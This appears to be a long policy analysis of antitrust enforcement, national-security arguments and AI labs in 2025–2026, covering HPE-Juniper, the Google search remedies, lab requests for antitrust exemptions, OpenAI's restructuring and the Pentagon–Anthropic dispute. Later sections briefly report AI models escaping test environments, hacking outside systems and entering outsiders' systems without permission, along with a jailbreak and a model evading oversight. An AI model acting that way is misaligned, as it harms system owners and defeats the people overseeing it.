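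These critics' main economic argument is about incentives. Ellis and Frederick draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1962 that a monopolist can gain less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention replaces the monopolist's own sales. If a new product would earn $12 billion and cost $3 billion to develop, a newcomer gains $9 billion. A monopolist loses $1 billion if the new product replaces an existing one that earns $10 billion. The calculation changes if the monopolist expects someone else to launch the product anyway, since it would then lose the $10 billion in either case. The threat of new competitors can therefore give a monopolist a reason to innovate, and the bills were meant to preserve that threat.

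The rise in invention after the AT&T breakup is better evidence than most of the examples in the letters. The American Economic Liberties Project, for instance, argued that TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, exists only because Facebook killed Vine, an American rival. Facebook did cut off Vine's access to its users' friend lists, but Twitter owned Vine and closed it, so Facebook was not solely to blame.

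In the same letter, the critics also warned that monopolies "pool risk" and make attractive targets for spies. They cited FBI warnings about Chinese and Russian efforts to recruit employees, which show that big companies are targets but not that several smaller ones would defend themselves better. The danger of relying on one supplier is easier to see in rockets, where United Launch Alliance's Atlas V depended on Russian engines.

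The third objection is that the companies' interests in China make them unreliable champions. Apple assembled almost all its iPhones there, and in 2017 it agreed to store Chinese users' iCloud data on servers in China, under a state-owned company's control. Google developed a censored search engine for China and dropped it only after protests, many from its own employees. *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a Senate committee in April 2025 that the company had helped China with AI while building an $18 billion business there. Meta rejected her account.

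The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, answered that any American company that wants to sell in China has to please the country's leaders (ITIF (2022)). That is a reasonable defense of the companies' motives, but it weakens the claim that they will act in the national interest when it costs them money. Still, a breakup would not by itself end the dependence on China, because an independent iPhone company would have the same factories there. Export controls and data rules address that dependence more directly.

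### Early versions about AI

People applied the China argument to AI before anyone had brought an antitrust case against an AI lab. Lord's declaration listed AI among the military technologies that would depend on 5G. Phillips cited a 2020 study by Dakota Foster and Zachary Arnold of how breaking up the technology giants might affect the Pentagon's access to AI. Foster and Arnold expected AI research to continue after a breakup, but thought the breakup could affect which applications the military got.

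Ellis and Frederick thought newer companies would serve the military better. They pointed to Anduril, which makes autonomous vehicles and won a government contract worth almost $1 billion in 2022, and to Shield AI, which makes software that flies aircraft without GPS. They also noted that Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had 10 percent of their AI research labs in China at the end of 2020. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that Google's research there "indirectly benefits the Chinese military." Anduril and Shield AI show that small companies can win defense work, but both build products for the military, and neither was trying to match Google's spending on general AI research.

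American Edge later ran Facebook advertisements against AI regulation. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. The group had used much the same argument against the platform competition bills. Some AI rules concern safety instead, and the size of China's investment does not show whether a particular testing or reporting requirement would slow American companies enough to matter.

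## Antitrust and the AI companies, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, antitrust cases were beginning to affect who could use AI software, own shares in AI companies and get the data that AI products need. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Google, the defendants in two of these cases, argued that a strict remedy would harm national security. In 2026, the labs that train the most capable AI models asked for antitrust protection so that they could coordinate with each other on safety.

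### HPE's security argument

HPE hired three advisers in January 2025, the month the Justice Department sued to stop it from buying Juniper Networks. Judge Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described their connections in his order. William Levi had been chief of staff to the attorney general in Trump's first term and recommended candidates for senior Justice Department jobs in the second. Mike Davis was an old friend of Gail Slater, who was about to take over the Antitrust Division. Arthur Schwartz reportedly knew the vice president and the CIA director, and he concentrated on the security agencies. Besides the May meetings at the CIA and the Pentagon, HPE executives talked to the chief information officer of the National Security Agency and to people connected to the National Security Council.

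The public version of the security argument was about Huawei. *Why the Trump DOJ Should Dismiss the HPE Juniper Case*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the merger would help two American companies compete better in an industry that Huawei dominates. But the lawsuit concerned wireless networks for large organizations in the United States, where Cisco, HPE and Juniper together held over 70 percent of the market. For the trial, HPE argued that the merger would help it compete with Cisco. Judges had rejected that kind of argument before, most recently in 2024, when Kroger tried to buy a rival supermarket chain.

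The merger might still have helped HPE win customers from Huawei abroad. Antitrust law gives that benefit little weight, because the Supreme Court's 1963 decision on bank mergers does not let a benefit in one market excuse harm in another. HPE would have needed to present it as a security benefit, and Judge Pitts never saw any evidence it showed the intelligence agencies. He wrote that the record contained no evidence of other effects on the general public, apart from the states' concerns about how the government had made the deal.

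In June HPE bypassed Slater and met with Chad Mizelle, the Justice Department's chief of staff. They discussed national security, the lawsuit and HPE's fear that an activist investor would try to take control of the company. Mizelle passed the talks to Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general, who settled the case nine days after that meeting. It is hard to tell how much the security argument mattered, since the government also had a real chance of losing at trial. Slater's deputy, Roger Alford, testified that, according to Slater, Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve a settlement.

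On the evening of June 27, HPE's chief legal officer sent Woodward a draft of the competitive impact statement that the government had to publish. William Rinner, another of Slater's deputies, testified that the department removed a promise about prices and made no other significant changes. Similarly, AT&T drafted the Pentagon's letter in 1953.

### What HPE gave up

HPE offered more than the decree contains. Its "Invest in America" plan promised $70 billion of spending over five years, a specified level of American employment and commitments on H-1B visas (for skilled foreign workers). The last drafts added $75 million for university engineering programs. HPE described these promises as legally binding. It also offered not to raise prices for a year except for inflation, with a $70 million fine if it broke that promise. The Justice Department removed both the plan and the price offer hours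 before filing. HPE's chief legal officer assumed that officials did not want to set a precedent on prices. The company told the court that no side deal existed.

The decree's main concession on AI is the license to Juniper's network management software, which uses machine learning to find the cause of a bad connection. Juniper got the technology when it bought the startup Mist Systems in 2019. Over the next five years, Juniper's North American market share rose from 1.7 to 10.7 percent. HPE ran an internal program called "Beat Mist," and its chief executive told the head of its wireless business that Mist was "your biggest threat."

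The license is perpetual and worldwide, but HPE can keep using the code. Techzine's *HPE can finally take over Juniper after settling with the US government* quotes HPE as saying it would auction licenses to up to two bidders. The buyer can hire up to 25 Juniper salespeople in addition to the engineers. The decree originally limited how many other Juniper employees the buyer could hire, but the parties dropped that limit after the public comments.

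The states said the license left out the features that made Mist attractive, including its user interface and a virtual assistant called Marvis. Their technical expert thought a licensee would need 12 to 24 months of past network data to get reliable results. HPE's chief AI officer answered that one to four weeks was enough, and HPE called Marvis a marketing label for functions that were mostly in the license or widely available. Pitts largely accepted HPE's answers and concluded that the code would help a competitor but not turn it into another Juniper.

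The other concession, the sale of the Instant On business, looks even smaller. The states' expert calculated that Instant On had 0.1 percent of the relevant market in 2024. HPE pointed to larger customers such as Domino's Pizza and T-Mobile, and Pitts thought a buyer could use the business as a foothold.

The 1956 AT&T decree let any applicant license Bell's patents, whereas only auction winners approved by the government can get Juniper's code from HPE. However, because source code is secret, the licensee gets working technology as well as a legal right. It also gets some of the people who understand the technology, and the 1952 transistor symposium suggests that their help can matter more than the price of the license.

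### The Tunney Act ruling and Slater's reply

The government violated the Tunney Act by telling the public in its filing that it had considered only one alternative to the settlement, a full trial. The states' investigation showed that it had also considered a much larger divestiture, the investment plan and the promise on prices. The parties argued that an alternative counts only if both sides were willing to accept it. Pitts rejected this because the Act refers to alternatives the United States considered, whether or not the defendant would have agreed.

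He still approved the decree on August 12, 2026. His main precedent was a 1981 case in which an appeals court upheld a decree even though the government had responded late to public comments. He therefore asked whether the missing disclosures had harmed anyone, and found that the states had repaired the damage by uncovering the facts themselves. That reasoning gives a company little reason to disclose its lobbying, because it would face no consequences whether or not anyone investigated.

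The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* said the court approved the decree under duress after the administration threatened to dismiss the case. Pitts wrote only that there was a reasonable chance the government would drop the case if he refused. The decree leaves the states free to challenge the merger themselves. In *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons*, Syracuse University law professor Shubha Ghosh counted the Tunney Act's continued viability among the lessons of the case, a more positive view than that of the experts who wondered whether the Act was finished.

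Slater had answered the security argument in public eleven months earlier, while she still ran the Antitrust Division. She attacked the idea that strengthening monopolies could give the country economic security (Vasant, 2025, *US DOJ's Slater warns against national champions, empowering monopolies for security*). "National champions are too often national chokepoints," she said, according to PYMNTS, and she cited the administration's defense of the HPE deal as an example of the thinking she opposed. She took the same position on AI in a speech at Fordham, as the title *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition* shows.

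The HPE case supports her more than it supports the champions argument. The technology HPE wanted came from a startup and improved partly because Juniper was using it to take customers from two larger companies. The merger left customers who distrust Cisco with one fewer large supplier. But competition with Huawei takes place mostly abroad, and the case does not show that HPE and Juniper would have done better there as separate companies.

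The department fired Alford and Rinner in July 2025 for what it called insubordination, and Slater resigned the following February. She later defended herself against allegations that she had misrepresented what the HPE-Juniper merger meant for national security. MLex's *Slater defends role in US DOJ review of HPE-Juniper merger* quotes her as "deeply concerned" by the allegations.

### The Google search case

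In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google paid Apple, phone makers and others to make it the default search engine, spending $26.3 billion in 2021. The defaults brought Google more users, whose queries and clicks helped it improve its results. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, so its rivals had far less data to learn from, especially about rare queries.

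That November the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. It also wanted Google to give up its investments in AI companies that might compete with search, mainly a stake of about 14 percent in Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would depress its value and make it harder to raise money. A demand meant to protect competition could therefore have weakened one of Google's strongest competitors in AI. In March 2025 the government dropped this demand, saying that it could have unintended consequences in a changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

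In November 2024 Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the government's plan, which included a sale of Chrome, would damage America's technological leadership. In March 2025 a spokesman said the plan would harm national security, and the company later argued that it would hold back American innovation in a race with China. The platform companies had made this argument in 2021, and Google added AI to it. Google also raised a more specific concern, that a new owner of Chrome might protect its users less well. Its claims about China did not include an estimate of how much research a sale would prevent.

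In September 2025, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal restraints and that a sale would be messy and risky, so Google's argument about China does not explain the outcome. He also thought competition from AI chatbots had changed the case. He banned exclusive distribution contracts but let Google keep paying for defaults, and in December he limited default agreements to one year.

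Google must also give competitors a copy of part of its search index, the catalog of web pages from which it draws its results, and some of the data it collects on how people use those results. Competitors can also buy search results from Google for a limited time while they build their own systems. The order excludes advertising data. AI companies can benefit too, because a chatbot that answers questions about current events needs a search engine. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked Google for access to its search results in 2024, and Google refused.

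Search records can reveal what individuals worry about, including soldiers and officials, so the order has security conditions. To qualify, a competitor must:

- meet data security standards that the government approves
- accept regular audits of its security and privacy practices
- show that it plans to invest in search and compete there
- pose no risk to the national security of the United States.

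The Justice Department and the states decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee of outside experts. Google must also apply privacy protections to the user data before sharing it. The last condition on the list could keep out a company under Chinese control, which answers one of the 2022 objections to the platform bills. It also gives officials a vague ground for refusing a competitor they dislike for other reasons. Still, a judge can use conditions like these to reduce a security risk without abandoning the remedy, much as the 1956 decree let federal agencies restrict sensitive technical information.

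Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause its duties to share data and supply search results during the appeal. The Justice Department and most of the states cross-appealed in February. Google is challenging the finding that it broke the law, so a complete victory would also end the data sharing.

A Virginia judge also found that Google held an illegal monopoly in advertising technology, but in September 2026 refused to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. The judge ordered changes in Google's conduct instead, so Google did not have to sell anything in either case.

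### The labs ask for protection

In 2026 AI companies asked for protection from antitrust law so that they could coordinate safety work or a slowdown, and OpenAI raised the issue with Congress. HPE and Google were defending themselves against government lawsuits, whereas the AI companies were asking for protection in advance, as the oil companies did when they joined voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

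Their request covered two very different activities, sharing security information and jointly slowing development. If one lab discovers that criminals can trick its model into writing malware, telling the others helps them fix the same weakness without harming anyone's customers. In a joint slowdown, labs agree to delay better products, which restricts output, and competition law treats such agreements with great suspicion.

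The labs have an understandable reason to want an agreement to delay releases. Suppose a lab expects to earn $200 million a month from a new model and would lose another $1 billion in customers if it released three months after its rival. Waiting alone would cost it $1.6 billion, but if both labs waited, each would lose only $600 million. A lab that would never delay alone might therefore accept a joint delay.

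An agreement among AI labs to slow down works the same way as a price-fixing agreement, in which each seller would like to charge more but fears losing customers if it does so alone. Someone has to judge whether the danger a slowdown avoids outweighs what customers lose, and the labs have a financial interest in the answer. A slowdown could also let the leading labs spend less on research while keeping newcomers behind them.

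*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year, and that the debate over AI safety had since made the effort more significant. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues that a separate bill, limited to security work, would help ensure that antitrust law does not deter legitimate cooperation against AI security risks.

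The FTC's chair and the administration objected to the labs' request, and in September subscribers sued. Federal officials cannot stop such private lawsuits, so the labs could still be sued even if the Justice Department promised not to sue them. Only a statute could remove the risk completely.

### Professional Engineers

The leading case against using safety to excuse limits on competition is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), and critics of the AI labs can quote it almost word for word. The society had about 69,000 members, and its ethics code forbade them to discuss fees with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. A city that wanted a bridge therefore could not compare prices from three firms. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed structures would kill people.

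The Supreme Court did not consider whether this was true. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that under the rule of reason, the test courts apply to most agreements, a defendant can justify its agreement by showing that it promotes competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public. That argument belongs in Congress, which can exempt an industry from antitrust law if persuaded.

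This is why the labs need a statute to agree on a slowdown. They would be arguing, much as the engineering society did, that competition pushes companies to do dangerous things. A lab could reply that the engineers had banned price comparisons for every project, however simple, while the labs might agree to delay only models that fail a particular test. The narrower agreement would be easier to defend, but the labs would still be justifying a limit on competition by arguing that competition is dangerous.

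The decision leaves room for safety standards. Stevens accepted that ethical rules may regulate and promote competition, for instance by stopping deception. Companies in an industry often write technical standards together, and courts usually judge these under the rule of reason because buyers gain from knowing that a product is safe. A shared method for testing dangerous abilities could count as such a standard if each lab stayed free to decide what to do with the results.

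Companies can even use standards to restrict competition. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. In another case, the government accused the American car makers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced smog. The companies had presented their joint work as an effort against pollution. They settled in 1969 with a consent decree, so no court decided whether the charge was true, but the case illustrates the risk that rivals who cooperate on safety will also agree not to outdo each other on it.

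### What the labs can already do

Several legal routes were open to the labs before they asked Congress for help.

| Route | What it allows | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | A lab can delay or withhold its own model. | It bears the whole cost. |
| Joint lobbying | Labs can ask together for a law that would slow them all down. | Congress has to pass it. |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it now intends to challenge a plan. | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue. |
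| Joint research law of 1984 | Courts apply the rule of reason, and registered ventures face single rather than triple damages. | It generally does not cover limits on members' separate research. |
| Cybersecurity law of 2015 | Companies can share information about cyber threats and defenses. | It does not permit price fixing or dividing markets. |
| Defense Production Act | The government can approve and supervise an agreement among competitors. | The government must start the process and make formal findings. |

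The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 would suit a shared laboratory that studies how to detect deceptive models, but not a promise by each lab to stop its own training runs. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress extended it into 2026 through temporary measures. It probably covers sharing information about an attempt to steal model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run a model. A warning that a new model tries to avoid human oversight fits the law less easily.

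Antitrust officials can also work faster than usual. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer companies' questions about public health projects within seven days. A similar promise to AI companies would settle most doubts about sharing safety research, which carries little antitrust risk anyway.

The Defense Production Act is the closest existing legal fit for a coordinated slowdown, since it requires federal observers at the companies' meetings and can protect the companies against private suits. But labs would be asking the government to find that restraining American AI serves national defense, and most arguments in this area support the opposite conclusion. A new antitrust exemption could borrow the Act's safeguards, such as transcripts and an expiry date, and specify which dangers justify a delay. Without such limits, Congress would be letting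 the companies restrict competition without requiring them to make anything safer.

### Proposals for judging security claims

Two proposals published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in November 2026 would have the government weigh security more systematically in antitrust enforcement. Surnow, who proposed the two-part test for going beyond consumer welfare, covers innovation, military purchasing and national champions. *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement* (Pearl, 2026) is mainly about timing. Pearl wants security experts to assess the consequences before the government commits to a case.

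Huxiu's *谷歌反垄断案背后* (2026) is a Chinese account of an article by Matt Pearl, who runs the center's strategic technologies program. He thinks a company in AI, chips or data centers needs customers around the world to pay for its investment. If it loses foreign customers because of a breakup, a Chinese competitor may win them permanently. In the Google search case, he says, the court considered cybersecurity and sensitive data, but nobody with security expertise assessed the effect on American technology or on competition with China.

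Pearl wants the government to assess a company's security claim rather than grant an exemption. The company would have to identify the capability at risk and explain step by step how an antitrust case would damage it, and security officials would check the claim independently. The government would then use the assessment, together with the usual analysis of competition, to decide whether and when to sue and what remedy to seek.

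This would have improved several earlier decisions. Lovett's 1952 request and Charles Wilson's 1953 letter would both have failed, because nobody at the Pentagon had checked AT&T's claims. Ellen Lord's declaration for Qualcomm would have needed an estimate of how much research the injunction would prevent.

The proposals have weaknesses. Huxiu observes that by Pearl's logic a company could claim a strategic loss in most enforcement actions, so the procedure for testing the claim is crucial. Officials also need to hear from someone other than the company. HPE met the CIA and the Pentagon without its competitors or the Antitrust Division's trial staff present, and an assessment based on such meetings would be independent only in name. If the assessment stays classified, the judge and the public cannot check it. In 1981 the Pentagon's study of the AT&T breakup at least became evidence in open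 court, where the government's lawyers could answer it.

An assessment would also have to count the harm to security from leaving a monopoly intact. A monopoly can leave the military with a single supplier, as happened in the launch industry after 2006, and it can discourage the startups that produce the next technology. An official who looks only for harm from a breakup will nearly always find some. Surnow's approach would be hard to apply for a related reason. The consumer welfare standard already counts harm to the Pentagon as a buyer, including lower quality and less innovation, so the cases that need a wider standard are those where the security benefit is hardest to measure.

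Phillips proposed instead to keep security out of antitrust and leave it to officials acting under other laws. In the HPE case, antitrust lawyers could judge whether the merger would help customers who wanted an alternative to Cisco, but American law gave no one formal power to decide whether the country needed a bigger rival to Huawei. HPE instead argued for one in private meetings.

Some countries have such a power, and an OECD paper on security and competition law cites the German and French laws. In Germany the competition authority judges mergers on competition alone, and the economics minister can then authorize a merger it has blocked if the public benefit outweighs the harm to competition. In 2019 the minister authorized a merger between Miba and Zollern, two makers of industrial bearings, on condition that they invest €50 million in research. The public could see who had overruled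 the competition authority and what the companies had to do in return.

A minister's formal power to override merger decisions does not remove lobbying. In 2016 a German court suspended a minister's approval of a supermarket merger, partly because his private talks with the companies raised doubts about his impartiality. But opponents had a decision to challenge and a minister to hold responsible. European Union law has no comparable override for mergers that the European Commission reviews. In 2019 the Commission blocked Siemens and Alstom from combining their train businesses, although the French and German governments wanted a champion to compete with China's state-owned train maker. The Commission judged that the Chinese company was unlikely to enter the European market in the foreseeable future.

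The OECD paper also cites a 2026 decision by Australia's competition authority that let the major fuel companies coordinate supplies, with conditions. Australian companies can apply for such permission before they act, and the authority weighs the public benefit against the harm to competition. The AI labs want something similar, but in Australia an independent authority decides each request and can attach duties to its approval.

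## What governments have obtained from AI labs, 2025 and 2026

American officials have already bargained with AI labs over how the labs develop, release and sell their models. They used other powers, without bringing an antitrust case.

| Bargain | Source of leverage | Duty sought | Who can enforce it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring, October 2025 | Two state attorneys general could sue to protect a charity's assets | Keep the nonprofit in control, let its safety committee stop releases, warn the states of major changes | The attorneys general | California's agreement lasts until both sides end it |
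| The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Military contracts and the power to exclude a supplier | Drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which Anthropic refused to do | The Defense Department, subject to the courts | Until the department or a court lifts the designation |
| Early access to models, June 2026 | Export controls | Show new models to the government before release, and hold some back | Mainly the Commerce Department | No published end date |
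| White House Accord, September 2026 | Publicity, and the possibility of a law | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | No end date |

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and ending the nonprofit's control. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, the nonprofit would have run philanthropic projects with no explicit connection to AI safety.

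A nonprofit has no shareholders who can sue if its directors give away its assets, so state attorneys general do that job. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which for OpenAI meant "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. The extent of his authority over a Delaware company was disputed, and OpenAI (2025) mentioned the dispute in a letter to him that May.

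A long court fight would have been risky for OpenAI because its investor SoftBank could reduce a planned investment if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. Bonta was ready to sue, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Asianet Newsable summarized. OpenAI had spent months stressing its importance to California's economy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Bonta that he wanted to stay in California and would not leave or sue the state if Bonta blocked the plan. OpenAI's economic argument resembles the claim that a company is indispensable to national defense, but it is based on jobs.

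In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. That October, Jennings announced that she would not object to the revised plan, and Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

The most important terms concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the company's. It can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see whatever its directors see. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the two, so this rule should help OpenAI's directors defend a costly delay if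 investors object.

The agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) also requires 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to its mission
- a reduction in the nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement does not let him veto it, so to stop it he would have to find a legal ground and go to court within three weeks. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. California can have quarterly meetings with the company's senior managers. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.

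Disputes over the California agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Because the agreement is a contract and not a consent decree, Bonta would have to prove a breach and win an order before OpenAI could face contempt. The terms cover only the two parties, so OpenAI's customers and employees probably cannot enforce them.

Some of the terms are weaker than they appear. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can choose to give up. OpenAI can also make material changes to the safety committee's authority after notifying Bonta, although another clause preserves the committee's power to halt releases. If OpenAI tried to remove that power, a judge would have to decide which clause prevails.

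OpenAI's nonprofit owns about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, and critics said questions remained about the safeguards on its independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The same people can serve on both boards, except that at least two nonprofit directors had to be off the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Its failed attempt to do so in November 2023 is better evidence for his conclusion. The board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

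Compliance is hard to judge because the committee works in private. The clearest test so far was a series of incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The power to stop a release does not help much if a model causes harm during testing. But the committee can also review how OpenAI develops its models, so the states had reason to ask what the committee knew.

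The agreements also require the company to give the nonprofit free use of its research, models and staff when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. Rivals and outside researchers get no such right, unlike the companies that could apply for Bell's patents after 1956. California also obtained a promise about headquarters that was unrelated to safety, much like the investment pledge HPE offered to get its merger approved.

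### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department used its leverage against a safety measure, because it wanted Anthropic to remove limits on the use of its AI. In July 2025 the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

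In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said officials had threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security. Anthropic refused to give way, and the department chose the designation. It issued the designation under two separate laws, and each version went to a different court.

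In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

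The government's best argument is that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses a weapon, and that a supplier should not be able to change or withdraw its product during an operation. That is a good reason to buy from another company, or to write continuity of service into the contract. It is a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a security threat, particularly when the company had stated its limits openly. Almost every lab can alter a model it runs on its own servers, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them.

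Anthropic's position also has a drawback, because a private company would be deciding which lawful military uses to allow. But companies can ordinarily decline work. Google did so when it left Project Maven in 2018, and it did not receive a designation like this.

The dispute matters for any future settlement with an AI lab because the same government would be negotiating it. In the 1950s the Pentagon protected AT&T partly because of its value to weapons programs. With Anthropic, officials used the company's defense work to put pressure on it, and other labs could see what might happen if they refused. The National (2026) contrasted the White House's commitment to deregulation with its readiness to intervene against this one company.

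### Early access to new models

Before 2026 the federal government tested unreleased models only with the labs' agreement. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and other leading labs joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a more formal process. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the national security agencies first build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, then design a framework through which a developer may ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to qualify. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

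Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting," according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. A mandatory version would have had little legal basis. It would need an existing or new statute, and the order cites none, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell them from foreign users. The models came back on July 1, after 19 days.

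According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the department apparently acted on a report from Amazon that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The article called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold for danger, and said the government's existing quarrel with Anthropic made the motive hard to determine. A real jailbreak in a model that is very good at hacking would be a serious reason to act quickly. No public evidence shows whether this one was serious enough to justify withdrawing the models, or whether a lab on better terms with the administration would have received the same order.

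The legal basis was doubtful too. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory fits a chatbot badly, because a user has only potential access to answers the model has yet to produce, and the department's own export bureau has said that potential access does not count as an export. The government could have tried to control the models themselves as listed items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration rule that would have created a category for model weights.

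Anthropic might therefore have won a lawsuit, but a lab loses customers every day that its best model is unavailable, and a court case can take months. This gives the government considerable power even when its legal position is weak. On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

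The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether participating labs may still share models with foreign governments. The last question affects labs that let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

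Early access is a narrow safety duty. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous in some other way could pass. A government that finds a problem has no published standard for deciding what the lab must fix. Outsiders can't check whether the labs have complied with the framework or whether officials have applied it evenly. The public evidence of compliance is mainly Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's limited release, both of which happened before the framework was finished.

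Commentators disagree about whether to build a mandatory system on the classified benchmark. The NYU center thinks it is a sound foundation because the government could measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The James Madison Institute fears that any checkpoint for new models would become a political tool, and the order against Anthropic makes that fear more plausible. A statute could reduce the danger by publishing the threshold and letting labs appeal.

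Stratfor warned that restricting releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. The technology platforms had made much the same argument against the 2021 antitrust bills. The warning about China did not stop the June 2026 restrictions, which the government justified on security grounds. Officials may find that argument less persuasive when they see the company's own product as the danger.

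### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei joined Trump at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

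In the months before the meeting, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered outsiders' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Some technology executives had also suggested slowing AI development to avoid losing control of the technology, according to the Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026).

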